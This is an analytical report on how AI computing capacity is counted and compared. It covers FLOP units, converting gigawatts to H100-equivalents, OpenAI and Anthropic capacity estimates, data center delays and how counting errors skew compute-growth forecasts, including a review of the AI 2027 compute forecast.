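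Some claims about chip performance have no unit. On an earnings call reported in CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that the performance of Google's new TPU 8i "is comparable, if not surpasses" that of Rubin. For a chip meant for running models, performance could mean arithmetic, memory speed or the cost of a token, and the comparison could easily come out differently for each.

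The most misleading comparisons are with traditional supercomputers. The Top500 list ranks these by how fast they solve a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which simulations of weather or nuclear weapons often need. El Capitan, a US government machine that took first place in 2024, reaches about 1.8 exaflops on this test. The site with 40,000 Rubins is slower than that in 64-bit arithmetic, even at its theoretical peak, but an advertiser could use its sparse 4-bit peak to call it 1,100 times as powerful. For someone who wants to train a language model, the most useful of the three comparisons is in H100-equivalents. El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD chips, each worth almost exactly one H100, so the Rubin site has about eight times as many H100-equivalents.

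Cloud companies do the same. In October 2025 Oracle announced a computing cluster of up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs with a peak of 16 zettaflops, or 16,000 exaflops. That is 20,000 trillion operations per second for each GPU, which matches the GB200's peak for sparse 4-bit arithmetic. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the same cluster would have a peak of 2,000 exaflops, an eighth as many.

### National totals

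Governments also set computing targets in exaflops, often without specifying the type of arithmetic. In 2025 the British government set a target of 420 "AI exaflops" of public computing for researchers by 2030, up from about 21. Most of the 21 came from one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs with the same peak speed as an H100. Dividing 21 exaflops by the number of GPUs gives about 3,850 trillion operations per second for each, close to Nvidia's 8-bit peak with sparsity. If the target uses the same unit, it requires about 106,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 425,000 if it refers to dense 16-bit arithmetic.

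Japan's plans are easier to interpret because Nvidia gives a chip count. It is working with the company Noetra on a national AI system with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. The system's sponsors could truthfully advertise 1,375 exaflops in sparse 4-bit arithmetic or 110 in dense 16-bit, and the first figure would make it look more than three times as big as the British target. Under the current 8-bit rule, the system has about 243,000 H100-equivalents, a little over twice as many as the British target if that target is stated in sparse 8-bit peaks.

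China's figures are harder to interpret. A government plan from October 2023 called for more than 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025, but the headline target didn't specify a number format, and the total included ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Reaching 300 exaflops would take about 300,000 H100s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, but 4.5 million in the 32-bit arithmetic of traditional computing, where an H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second.

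Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough check. About 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to a summary on its *AI chips* page. Ten percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 2 million, or about 2,000 exaflops in dense 16-bit arithmetic. China had probably not installed all of those chips, but even half would provide far more than 300 exaflops. The planners were therefore probably counting in 32-bit, which is also the convention in reports by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute.

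## How much computing does a gigawatt represent?

Many companies report their computing capacity in gigawatts without specifying the chips. Converting gigawatts into H100-equivalents requires knowing each chip's peak speed and how much power it needs as part of a working data center. Both vary by chip, so a gigawatt of GB200s provides nearly twice as many H100-equivalents as a gigawatt of H100s. The gigawatt figure can also be unclear, because it may or may not include cooling, and the site may be running, half built or only planned.

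### From the chip to the building

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but it can't work alone. It shares a server with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, the servers need switches to connect them, and the building needs cooling. Epoch AI adds these up in steps:

| Level | What it adds | Watts per H100 | Watts per GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The GPU alone | 700 | 1,200 |
| Server | Processors, memory and networking inside the server | 1,275 | 1,833 |
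| IT power | Switches between servers, management machines | 1,453 | 2,090 |
| Facility power at a PUE of 1.2 | Cooling, lighting, electrical losses | 1,744 | 2,508 |
| Facility power at a PUE of 1.4 | The same, in a less efficient building | 2,035 | 2,926 |

The server figures come from Nvidia's specifications for complete servers. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to get IT power, using a factor from Nvidia's reference design for GB200 systems that it applies to every chip. Its older database of GPU clusters omits this factor, so its total for the same H100s is 12% lower.

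Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. Operators usually report it as an annual average based on energy consumed. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. But a building's electrical supply must meet demand on the hottest days, when cooling takes the most power, so Epoch AI uses a "peak PUE" instead. It assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. For the 99 data centers in its database, Epoch AI estimates 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

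Leaving out these steps causes large errors. Dividing a gigawatt by an H100's 700 watts gives 1.43 million chips, but the site could run only about 690,000 if the gigawatt is IT power, and 490,000 if it is facility power with a PUE of 1.4. News reports in January 2026 put the power of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents at "over 10 GW", but that figure also covered only the chips. For GB200s, Epoch AI puts the whole facility's power at 2.44 times that of the GPUs. That ratio would raise the 10 GW to more than 24 GW.

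### H100-equivalents per gigawatt

With the IT power per chip, the rest of the conversion is short:

H100e per gigawatt = 1 billion watts ÷ IT watts per chip × H100e per chip

For the GB200, that is 1 billion ÷ 2,090 × 2.53, or 1.21 million. Using Epoch AI's values for other chips and its 8-bit rule gives:

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips per gigawatt | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 926 W | 1.08 million | 0.34 million |
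| H100 | 1,453 W | 0.69 million | 0.69 million |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 1.15 million | 0.75 million |
| GB300 | 2,216 W | 0.45 million | 1.14 million |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 0.48 million | 1.21 million |

These totals are all for a gigawatt of IT power. If a company means facility power, the totals have to be divided by the PUE. At a PUE of 1.4, a gigawatt of GB200s is equivalent to 0.86 million H100s.

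The Trainium2 value is the least certain because Amazon hasn't published the power its servers draw. The GB300 provides slightly less computing per gigawatt than the older GB200 because it draws more power but is no faster in 8-bit arithmetic.

Real sites vary even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia where Huawei's Ascend chips provide an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power. That is 0.48 million per gigawatt, less than an H100 site would have. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts a Google site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, or 0.84 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or 2.3 million per gigawatt. Its computing would grow by a factor of 4.5 while its power grew by two thirds, presumably because Google will install much more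 efficient chips.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI has published its computing capacity only as power. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, argued that the company's revenue grows in step with its computing. She gave its capacity as 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025, but didn't name the chips or say whether the gigawatts included cooling.

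Epoch AI treats the figures as year-end totals and converts the last one in three steps:

1. It adjusts the 1,900 megawatts for rounding, for possible errors in OpenAI's own count and for the chance that the figure includes cooling. The median result is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.
2. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
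3. It divides the power among those chips, using the IT watts for each type, and adds up their H100-equivalents.

The median estimate for OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The median is equivalent to 0.89 million per gigawatt, which is between the values for the H100 and the GB200. The same power would have supported 1.34 million H100-equivalents if OpenAI had used only H100s, and 2.36 million if it had used only GB200s. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed mix of chips, which nobody outside the company can check directly.

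Epoch AI gives 90% odds that OpenAI meant IT power, because technology companies more often quote power this way and because the alternative gives a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100-equivalents. The second reason is only as strong as the other evidence that OpenAI had more computing than that, and the best such evidence is the company's spending.

OpenAI's reported cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If it grew steadily, OpenAI was spending about $25 billion a year by December 2025. Epoch AI made a more careful version of this estimate and divided it by the rental prices of the time, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents. At $25 billion a year, OpenAI would have paid about $1.75 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's estimate is a useful check because it doesn't involve watts, but its 90% range of 1.14 to 2.41 million is too wide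 to settle what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt.

Other companies may not follow the same convention. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, reported a "nameplate" capacity of 1.0 GW for its two Colossus sites at the end of March 2026. The chips that Epoch AI thinks were there by about that date would need about 830 MW of IT power. Adding cooling at a PUE of 1.2 brings this to almost exactly 1.0 GW. SpaceX may have been quoting facility power, or its servers may draw more than Epoch AI assumes.

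Power can also grow at a different rate from computing. Friar wrote that OpenAI's "compute grew 3X year over year", which matches the growth in its gigawatts. But OpenAI was adding more efficient chips, and by Epoch AI's median estimates its computing grew 4.5 times in 2025, from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. This result is uncertain, because an estimate based on spending instead of power gives 506,000 for the end of 2024 and growth of only 3.2 times. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power directly, whereas the spending method requires converting yearly totals into a rate on one date.

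The earliest disclosed figure, 0.2 GW, is rounded and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so the 9.5-fold growth that Friar reported from 2023 to 2025 could have been anywhere from about 7-fold to 13-fold.

### Did Anthropic have 42% or 74% as much?

The evidence on Anthropic at the end of 2025 is much less consistent. In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 GW for 2025, or 74% of its own 1.9 GW, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42% as much as OpenAI.

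According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was using the memo to advertise its lead. That would give OpenAI a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity, yet the memo's figure is far higher than the spending suggests.

Rental prices show roughly how large the conflict is. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion in 2024, and steady growth would have brought it to a rate of about $11 billion a year by the end of 2025. At OpenAI's implied price of $1.75 an hour, that pays for 730,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate, based mainly on the memo's gigawatts, is 1.19 million. That estimate and the $11 billion can both be right only if Anthropic paid about $1.07 an hour.

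One of Epoch AI's explanations for the gap is timing, since the gigawatts describe the end of the year and the spending covers all of it. Adjusting for steady growth raises Anthropic's spending only from 42% to 44% of OpenAI's, so Anthropic would have had to add a lot of capacity in the last few months of the year for timing to explain the gap. It reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $24 billion, but that was partly because it started renting from SpaceX in May at $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic paid the full price for two months, the rest of its spending ran at about $14 billion a year, still only 56% of OpenAI's rate the previous December. Late growth probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it.

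Cheaper chips could explain more of the gap. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200, which has a similar peak speed. A discount of about that size on everything Anthropic rented would close the gap. But the estimate covers Google's own costs, and Google may not pass all the savings on to its customers. More than half of Anthropic's power also probably went to Amazon's Trainium2s, which the estimate doesn't cover.

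Those Trainium2s also provide less computing per gigawatt than Anthropic's other chips, so Anthropic's share of the computing should be smaller than its share of the power. The effect is modest. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic had 68% as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI.

The two companies may also have counted different things. If Anthropic's 1.4 GW included cooling and OpenAI's 1.9 GW didn't, a PUE of 1.2 would put Anthropic's IT power at about 1.2 GW, or 61% of OpenAI's. The computing that cloud companies use to serve Claude doesn't explain the difference between the two percentages, because removing it from Anthropic's totals would lower both.

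Epoch AI's estimates for Amazon's data centers support the higher percentage. At the end of 2025, an Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had an estimated 700,000 Trainium2s and over 600 megawatts of IT power. Another campus, in Mississippi, had an estimated computing capacity of 200,000 H100s, which Trainium2s would need around 265 megawatts to provide. Together the two come to 46% of OpenAI's 1.9 GW, before counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rented. Anthropic may have shared the Mississippi site, but 42% looks too low even if that site is excluded.

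### Announced, built and running

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are at least meant to describe computers that were running. Many of the gigawatts in the news describe something earlier:

| Stage | What exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A plan | OpenAI's goal of 30 GW by 2030 |
| Contracted | An agreement to buy or rent, often "up to" some amount | Anthropic's deal for up to 2 GW of AMD GPUs |
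| Built | Buildings, perhaps with chips inside | Z.ai's 1 GW site in July 2026 |
| Energized | Chips with enough power to run | OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 |
| Used | The electricity the site actually draws | On average, 60% to 80% of capacity |

Even a single company's figure can combine capacity at several stages. In the same memo, OpenAI told investors that it had "identified" more than 8 GW towards its 30 GW, which could mean anything from signed leases to land that looks suitable. The AMD deal described in *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* only sets an upper limit on what Anthropic will buy.

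SpaceX's plans are larger still. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that the company aims for about 13 GW in 2027 and had 3.6 GW under construction in November 2026. They have found sites for more than 9 GW and think the plan is possible. Two months earlier, when the target was 10 GW, many of their readers called it impossible.

A headline about SpaceX's chips shows how easily planned capacity turns into working capacity. In September 2026, Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, wrote that the company was nearing 1.44 million GPUs "in operation". The same headline mentioned that it was still building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring them fully online. Jin (2026), in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска*, has the parts of the total:

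- 230,000 GPUs in Colossus 1, from a list by Musk
- 550,000 GPUs in Colossus 2, from the same list
- 660,000 GB300s that SpaceX might start up in three batches by December, according to Sawyer Merritt, an investor and blogger

The last group makes up nearly half the total. At 2,216 watts each, those chips need about 1.5 GW of IT power, more than the new plant could supply even if cooling used no power. SpaceX also has other sources. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes dozens of temporary gas turbines. *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Musk said at the end of November that a new grid connection would add almost a gigawatt.

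Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, updated on November 27, estimates that the site has 1.475 million H100-equivalents. This doesn't confirm the figure of 1.44 million GPUs, which would come to about 3.3 million H100-equivalents. The 550,000 GPUs on Musk's list for Colossus 2 already account for 1.39 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's estimate covers the building where SpaceX planned to put the new GB300s, only a small fraction of them were running by November 27. SpaceXAI also shares the site with Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and Reflection.

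Z.ai's 1 GW site is harder to judge. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report in July 2026 that the company had finished building the site with only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. Shares in the company, formerly called Zhipu, rose 37% (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*).

If the chips are about as efficient as those at Huawei's Horinger site, a full gigawatt of IT power would give Z.ai 480,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a lot for a Chinese developer, but only 40% of what a gigawatt of GB200s provides. The full gigawatt may also be some way off. The report said that Z.ai had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs needs about 16 megawatts at Horinger's efficiency, so filling the site would take about 60 of them. Z.ai's clusters may be much larger than 10,000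 chips, but investors can learn very little from "1 GW" about how many chips it could use that month.

### How often capacity arrives late

The best figures on delays come from Sightline Climate, a research company that tracks 777 large data center projects, some of them unrelated to AI. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of those due in 2026 to be late. Developers had planned at least 16 GW for 2026, but by February only 5 GW was under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction. A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that capacity was unlikely to be ready by December.

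A second company, SynMax, reached a similar figure from satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that major U.S. projects due in 2026, including some for Microsoft and OpenAI, were likely to be more than three months late. The companies denied it.

Only the 26% describes what happened, and it counts projects, not gigawatts. Sightline found that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers, so the share of capacity that arrived late may have been lower. Late projects usually get built, and Sightline had counted just nine cancellations, but some projects shrink or stop. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight data center in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure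 gives it an edge over Anthropic* notes that OpenAI paused a British project while it was promoting its lead to investors.

Requests for grid connections also overstate future capacity. Developers don't know where they will get permits and power first, so they often pursue several sites at once. If a company that needs 500 megawatts applies to three utilities for the full amount, adding up the utilities' lists would give 1,500 megawatts. Latitude Media reports that utilities have received a flood of such "phantom" requests, but gives no figure for how many are duplicates. Total requested power is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many chips will run.

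### Capacity and electricity use

A site's capacity is the most power it can draw, and it usually draws less. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers average 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site with 1 GW of facility power would use 8.76 terawatt-hours a year at full capacity, but 5.3 to 7.0 terawatt-hours at 60% to 80%.

Estimating a site's capacity from its electricity bill is less precise. A site that uses 6 terawatt-hours in a year draws 0.68 GW on average, but its capacity could be anywhere from 0.86 to 1.14 GW. Treating 0.68 GW as the capacity would underestimate the number of chips the site can hold. The ordinary average PUE is the right one for calculations with yearly energy, and the peak PUE is the right one for calculations with capacity.

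The 60% to 80% figure also doesn't measure how much arithmetic the chips do. A chip waiting for data still draws power, and Reflection trained Beam at only 18% of its GPUs' peak speed.

### Why planners still use power

Gigawatts are a poor measure of computing, but they are useful to people who plan and finance data centers. A site's grid connection and cooling can last through several generations of chips, and they limit how many chips the owner can run at any time. The owner may not yet know which chips it will buy. OpenAI's 30 GW would amount to about 36 million H100-equivalents with GB200s, or 69 million at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028.

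Power is also a fairly good guide to cost. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time, even as their speed per watt has improved. It therefore estimates the cost of every site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. The definition of power matters here too, because a gigawatt of facility power typically costs only $30 billion.

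Outsiders can check a data center's power much more easily than its chip count, because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it stands outside. Epoch AI buys satellite images, counts the cooling units and their fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove. At one building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same figure.

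Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas, estimates of each building's facility power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially misidentified the cooling equipment and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The building was too small for that much power, and the researchers later learned what the equipment was.

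Satellite images can show that a site has cooling, but they often don't show who is using the chips inside. Some sites, such as Amazon's standard data centers, are also hard to measure because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside. One of these data centers can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

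## How do counting errors distort forecasts of compute growth?

Forecasters usually measure how fast compute has grown and assume that it will keep growing at about the same rate. A counting error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't change that rate. If an analyst's estimates are all double the true figures, they still triple whenever the true figures triple. The forecast will be too high by the same factor of two in every future year.

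An error that changes over time does more damage, because it looks like growth. Suppose compute truly grows 3× a year, and an analyst's estimates are right at first but four times too high three years later:

| Year | True compute | Overestimate | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1× | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.6× | 4.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.5× | 23 |
| 3 | 27 | 4× | 108 |
| 7 (forecast) | 2,187 | 25× | 55,500 |

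The estimates rise 108-fold in three years, or 4.8× a year. Extending that rate for four more years gives a forecast about 25 times too high. If the analyst learned in year 3 that the true level was 27 and restarted from there, but kept the 4.8× rate, the forecast for year 7 would still be more than six times too high.

In general, if an overestimate grows from nothing to a factor of k over T years of data, a forecast H years ahead will be too high by:

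k^(1 + H/T)

A forecast that looks as far ahead as the data go back squares the error, so a factor of 4 becomes 16. A longer record makes the forecast error much smaller. With 15 years of data, the same fourfold drift would raise estimated growth from 3× to only 3.3× a year, and a four-year forecast would be less than six times too high.

### Where drift comes from

Changes in number format can distort forecasts. When developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit training, their chips can perform up to twice as many operations per second, and Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Our World in Data's chart *Notable AI models* republishes the training totals on the same basis. According to Epoch AI, new formats took three to four years to spread widely in the past. Doubling over that time adds 19% to 26% a year, so if developers' hardware otherwise improved 3× a year, their FLOP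 could grow by 3.6× to 3.8× a year. The totals would be correct, but a forecaster who extended the trend would be assuming that developers could keep halving the number of bits.

Utilization can change over time too. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, ran at about 35% of the BF16 peak, and Beam in 2026 ran at about 17%. A different choice of three models might show no decline. But if typical utilization did halve over three years while analysts kept assuming 40%, the compute they estimated from accelerator-hours would outgrow actual compute by 26% a year.

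Less disclosure makes estimates noisier, which matters most for analysts who track only the largest runs. Suppose five developers each train a model with 1e26 FLOP. If outsiders' errors are independent and usually within a factor of 3, the highest of the five estimates will typically be about 2.2e26. If the errors are usually within a factor of 10, it will be about 5e26, more than twice as high, although no developer used more compute. If disclosure worsened this much over three years, the highest estimate would seem to grow by an extra third each year.

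Missing data can instead make growth look slower than it is. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and Our World in Data points out that many of these are the newest leading models. If some of them used more compute than any model with an estimate, the highest recorded figure is too low.

### Seven, nine or ten months

Even without errors, the growth rate depends on what the analyst measures and over which years. These are some of the trends published since 2025:

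| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, all major makers | 2022 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| AI chips sold, all major makers | Since 2024 | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Total stock of Nvidia chips | 2019 to 2024 | 10 months | 2.3× |
| AI supercomputers, by performance | 2019 to 2025 | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Largest data center, by computing capacity | Since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3× |
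| Largest data center, by power | Since mid-2024 | 10 months | 2.3× |

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over five years, a quantity grows about 380-fold if it doubles every 7 months, about 100-fold if it doubles every 9 months, and 64-fold if it doubles every 10.

The first two rows both measure growth in chip sales, but over different periods. Epoch AI presents the 7-month figure in the first row as growth in the world's total computing capacity, but calculated it from the chips sold each quarter. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. The 7-month trend includes that surge, while *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* starts its trend in 2024, after most of the surge had passed.

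The data behind the 7-month figure are also incomplete for the first and last quarters, which distorts the growth rate in opposite directions. Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025 covered only about a month of sales by Nvidia and Google. Fitting a trend to all 16 quarters in the table gives growth of 3.4× a year, close to the published 3.3×, while leaving out the first and last quarters gives 3.9×. Epoch AI therefore probably included them, which on balance made growth look slower.

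The other problem makes growth look faster. The data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in 2024, so total sales jump when these companies are added. They accounted for 25% of sales in the first quarter of 2024, and the trend is based on quarterly sales. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal because they made up less than 10% of the total at that point, but that figure is their share of all chips sold since 2022. With only Nvidia and Google included, the complete quarters give growth of 3.6× instead of 3.9×. The two problems happen to roughly cancel out, and all of these results are within Epoch AI's 90% range of 2.7× to 4.1×.

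The Nvidia-only trend in Epoch AI's older data starts in 2019, several years before the boom. It also measures a stock, which responds slowly to a change in sales because it includes every chip still in use. In the last year of that series, the stock grew 2.7×, faster than its average. The older data also have a higher starting point for the boom, which makes growth afterwards slower. They show Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, adding more than 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2022, compared with about 230,000 in the newer sales data. The older series may include smaller Ampere chips that the newer one leaves out.

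If sales grew at a constant rate for long enough, the stock would grow at the same rate. After a surge in sales, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while. The world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 13 million were added that year. If sales grow 2.5× in 2026, they will add about 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times the level a year earlier. Another year of 2.5× sales growth would raise the stock 2.6×.

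The best way to forecast the world's stock over the next year or two is to start with the current total and add expected sales, using the trend since 2024. The 7-month trend describes 2022 to 2025 well, but extending it assumes another surge like the one in 2023. A forecaster looking a decade ahead has reason to prefer a longer series, like the Nvidia one, because it includes both slow and fast years.

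None of the first three rows is much use for predicting the computing capacity of the largest site. Epoch AI tracks that separately and finds that the record has doubled every seven months since SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 opened. The trend has held so far, with capacity doubling every 6.9 months on average between Colossus 1 in September 2024 (100,000 H100-equivalents) and Colossus 2 in November 2026 (an estimated 1.475 million).

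A utility planning a grid connection should use the trend in power rather than compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that record power capacity doubles every 10 months, compared with 7 months for compute, because chips are doing more work per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a dataset of 500 machines, whose performance doubled every nine months while their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year.

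The trend since 2024 also covers so little time that a few quarters can change it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Google's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter, which helped keep the trend at 2.5×. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

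### OpenAI's 3.4 months

The best-known compute trend to fail appeared in OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute". OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than 11× a year. It had increased about 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in October 2017.

OpenAI's next landmark model, GPT-3, used far less compute than OpenAI's trend implied. AlphaGo Zero had used roughly 1,900 petaflop/s-days. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run in May 2020 would have used about 550 times as much. GPT-3, published that month, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. A forecast based on the trend would have been nearly 300 times too high.

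OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4e26 FLOP. That is nearly 6,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, which implies a doubling time of between eight and nine months. Had the 2018 trend continued, compute would have grown by a factor of about 3 billion, roughly half a million times the estimated growth.

Counting errors can explain very little of this. The chart covered about 18 doublings in five years. If OpenAI's estimates had drifted upward by a factor of four over that period, there would really have been 16 doublings, and the doubling time would have been 3.8 months instead of 3.4. The main problem was that the growth could not last. AlexNet's developers had used two consumer GPUs, and within a few years large companies were training on hundreds or thousands of specialized chips. A company can make that jump only once,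 and after that it has to buy more chips or wait for better ones.

Choosing only the largest runs made the distortion worse, because the trend line ended with AlphaGo Zero, an unusual project. It learned by playing millions of games against itself, which took far more computing than most models of the time. In 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues studied a much larger set of models and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. OpenAI had cautioned against being confident that its trend would stop in the short term, but it did not predict that the trend would last until 2026.

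Forecasts based on more recent trends have been more accurate, but they may also be too high. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×. When it published that figure, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. Growth of 5× a year would have raised the record to 3.3e27 FLOP by the time of GPT-6 Astra, 14 months later. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than a third of that, and even growth of 4× a year would have given 2.5e27 FLOP.

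This is weak evidence of a slowdown because it compares just two models. Grok 4 may also have been ahead of the trend, and one of the many recent models without an estimate could have used more compute than GPT-6 Astra. But by the published numbers, a forecaster who extended the trend for little more than a year would have been wrong by a factor of three.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research by 2027. Its compute figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean used the supply of advanced packaging and fast memory to estimate how many chips the industry could make, and expected production to grow 1.65× a year. Better chips would multiply that by 1.35, for total compute growth of about 2.25× a year.

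| End of year | Dean's world total (H100e) | Total from Epoch AI's data (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million, if sales grow 2.5× |

The forecast for 2025 was accurate partly because two mistakes canceled out. Dean's figure for 2023, an estimate for a year already past, was two and a half times the total from Epoch AI's sales data. Those data start in 2022 and leave out some makers, but including Nvidia's older chips would add only about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Dean therefore started too high, but then expected the total to grow 4.5-fold in two years, while the sales data show about 12-fold growth. As a result, the two totals were nearly the same by the end of 2025.

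The forecast's accuracy depends on the definition used. Dean used total processing performance (TPP), the measure from US export law, which rates Nvidia's GB300 higher because of its 4-bit speed. He also left out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. Applying both rules to Epoch AI's data would raise the total from 20 million to roughly 21 million, so the forecast was about 15% too low. But if "available" means installed and running, the total was 12 million to 16 million, and the forecast was too high.

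Nobody has published a world total for the end of 2026 yet. If sales continue on their current trend, Dean's forecast of 40 million for that date will probably be about 25% too low. His forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027 could easily be too low as well, because the world total would get close to that even if quarterly sales stopped growing after December 2026.

Dean's prediction for the Rubin chip was too high by one measure and too low by another. He expected 6,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about six H100s. Nvidia's specification gives 4,000 trillion, so he was 50% too high. But Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s by TPP, the unit he used for his world total, so by that measure he was about a third too low.

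Two of his other assumptions could cause errors even if the chip totals are right. He converted chips into training compute at a fixed utilization of 40%. If developers get only 17%, as Reflection did for Beam, his FLOP figures will be about 2.4 times too high. He also allowed 750 watts of data center power for each H100-equivalent made in 2025. A GB200 needs about 990 watts per H100-equivalent even in an efficient building, so using his figures to plan power plants would have led to building too few.

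### How many models will pass a threshold?

Forecasts of the number of models above a legal threshold are more sensitive to errors, because they depend on the level of compute as well as its growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the compute of the largest run each year, then used past data to estimate how many other models would be close behind it. These were its projections for notable models above 1e26 FLOP:

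| Scenario | Start of 2027 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The median scenario had about 10 such models at the start of 2026 and assumed that the compute used in the largest run would grow 4.6× a year, doubling every five and a half months. If Epoch AI's estimates for recent models were all double the true values, each future model would reach the threshold five and a half months later than projected, and the count for the start of 2027 would be about 18 instead of 30.

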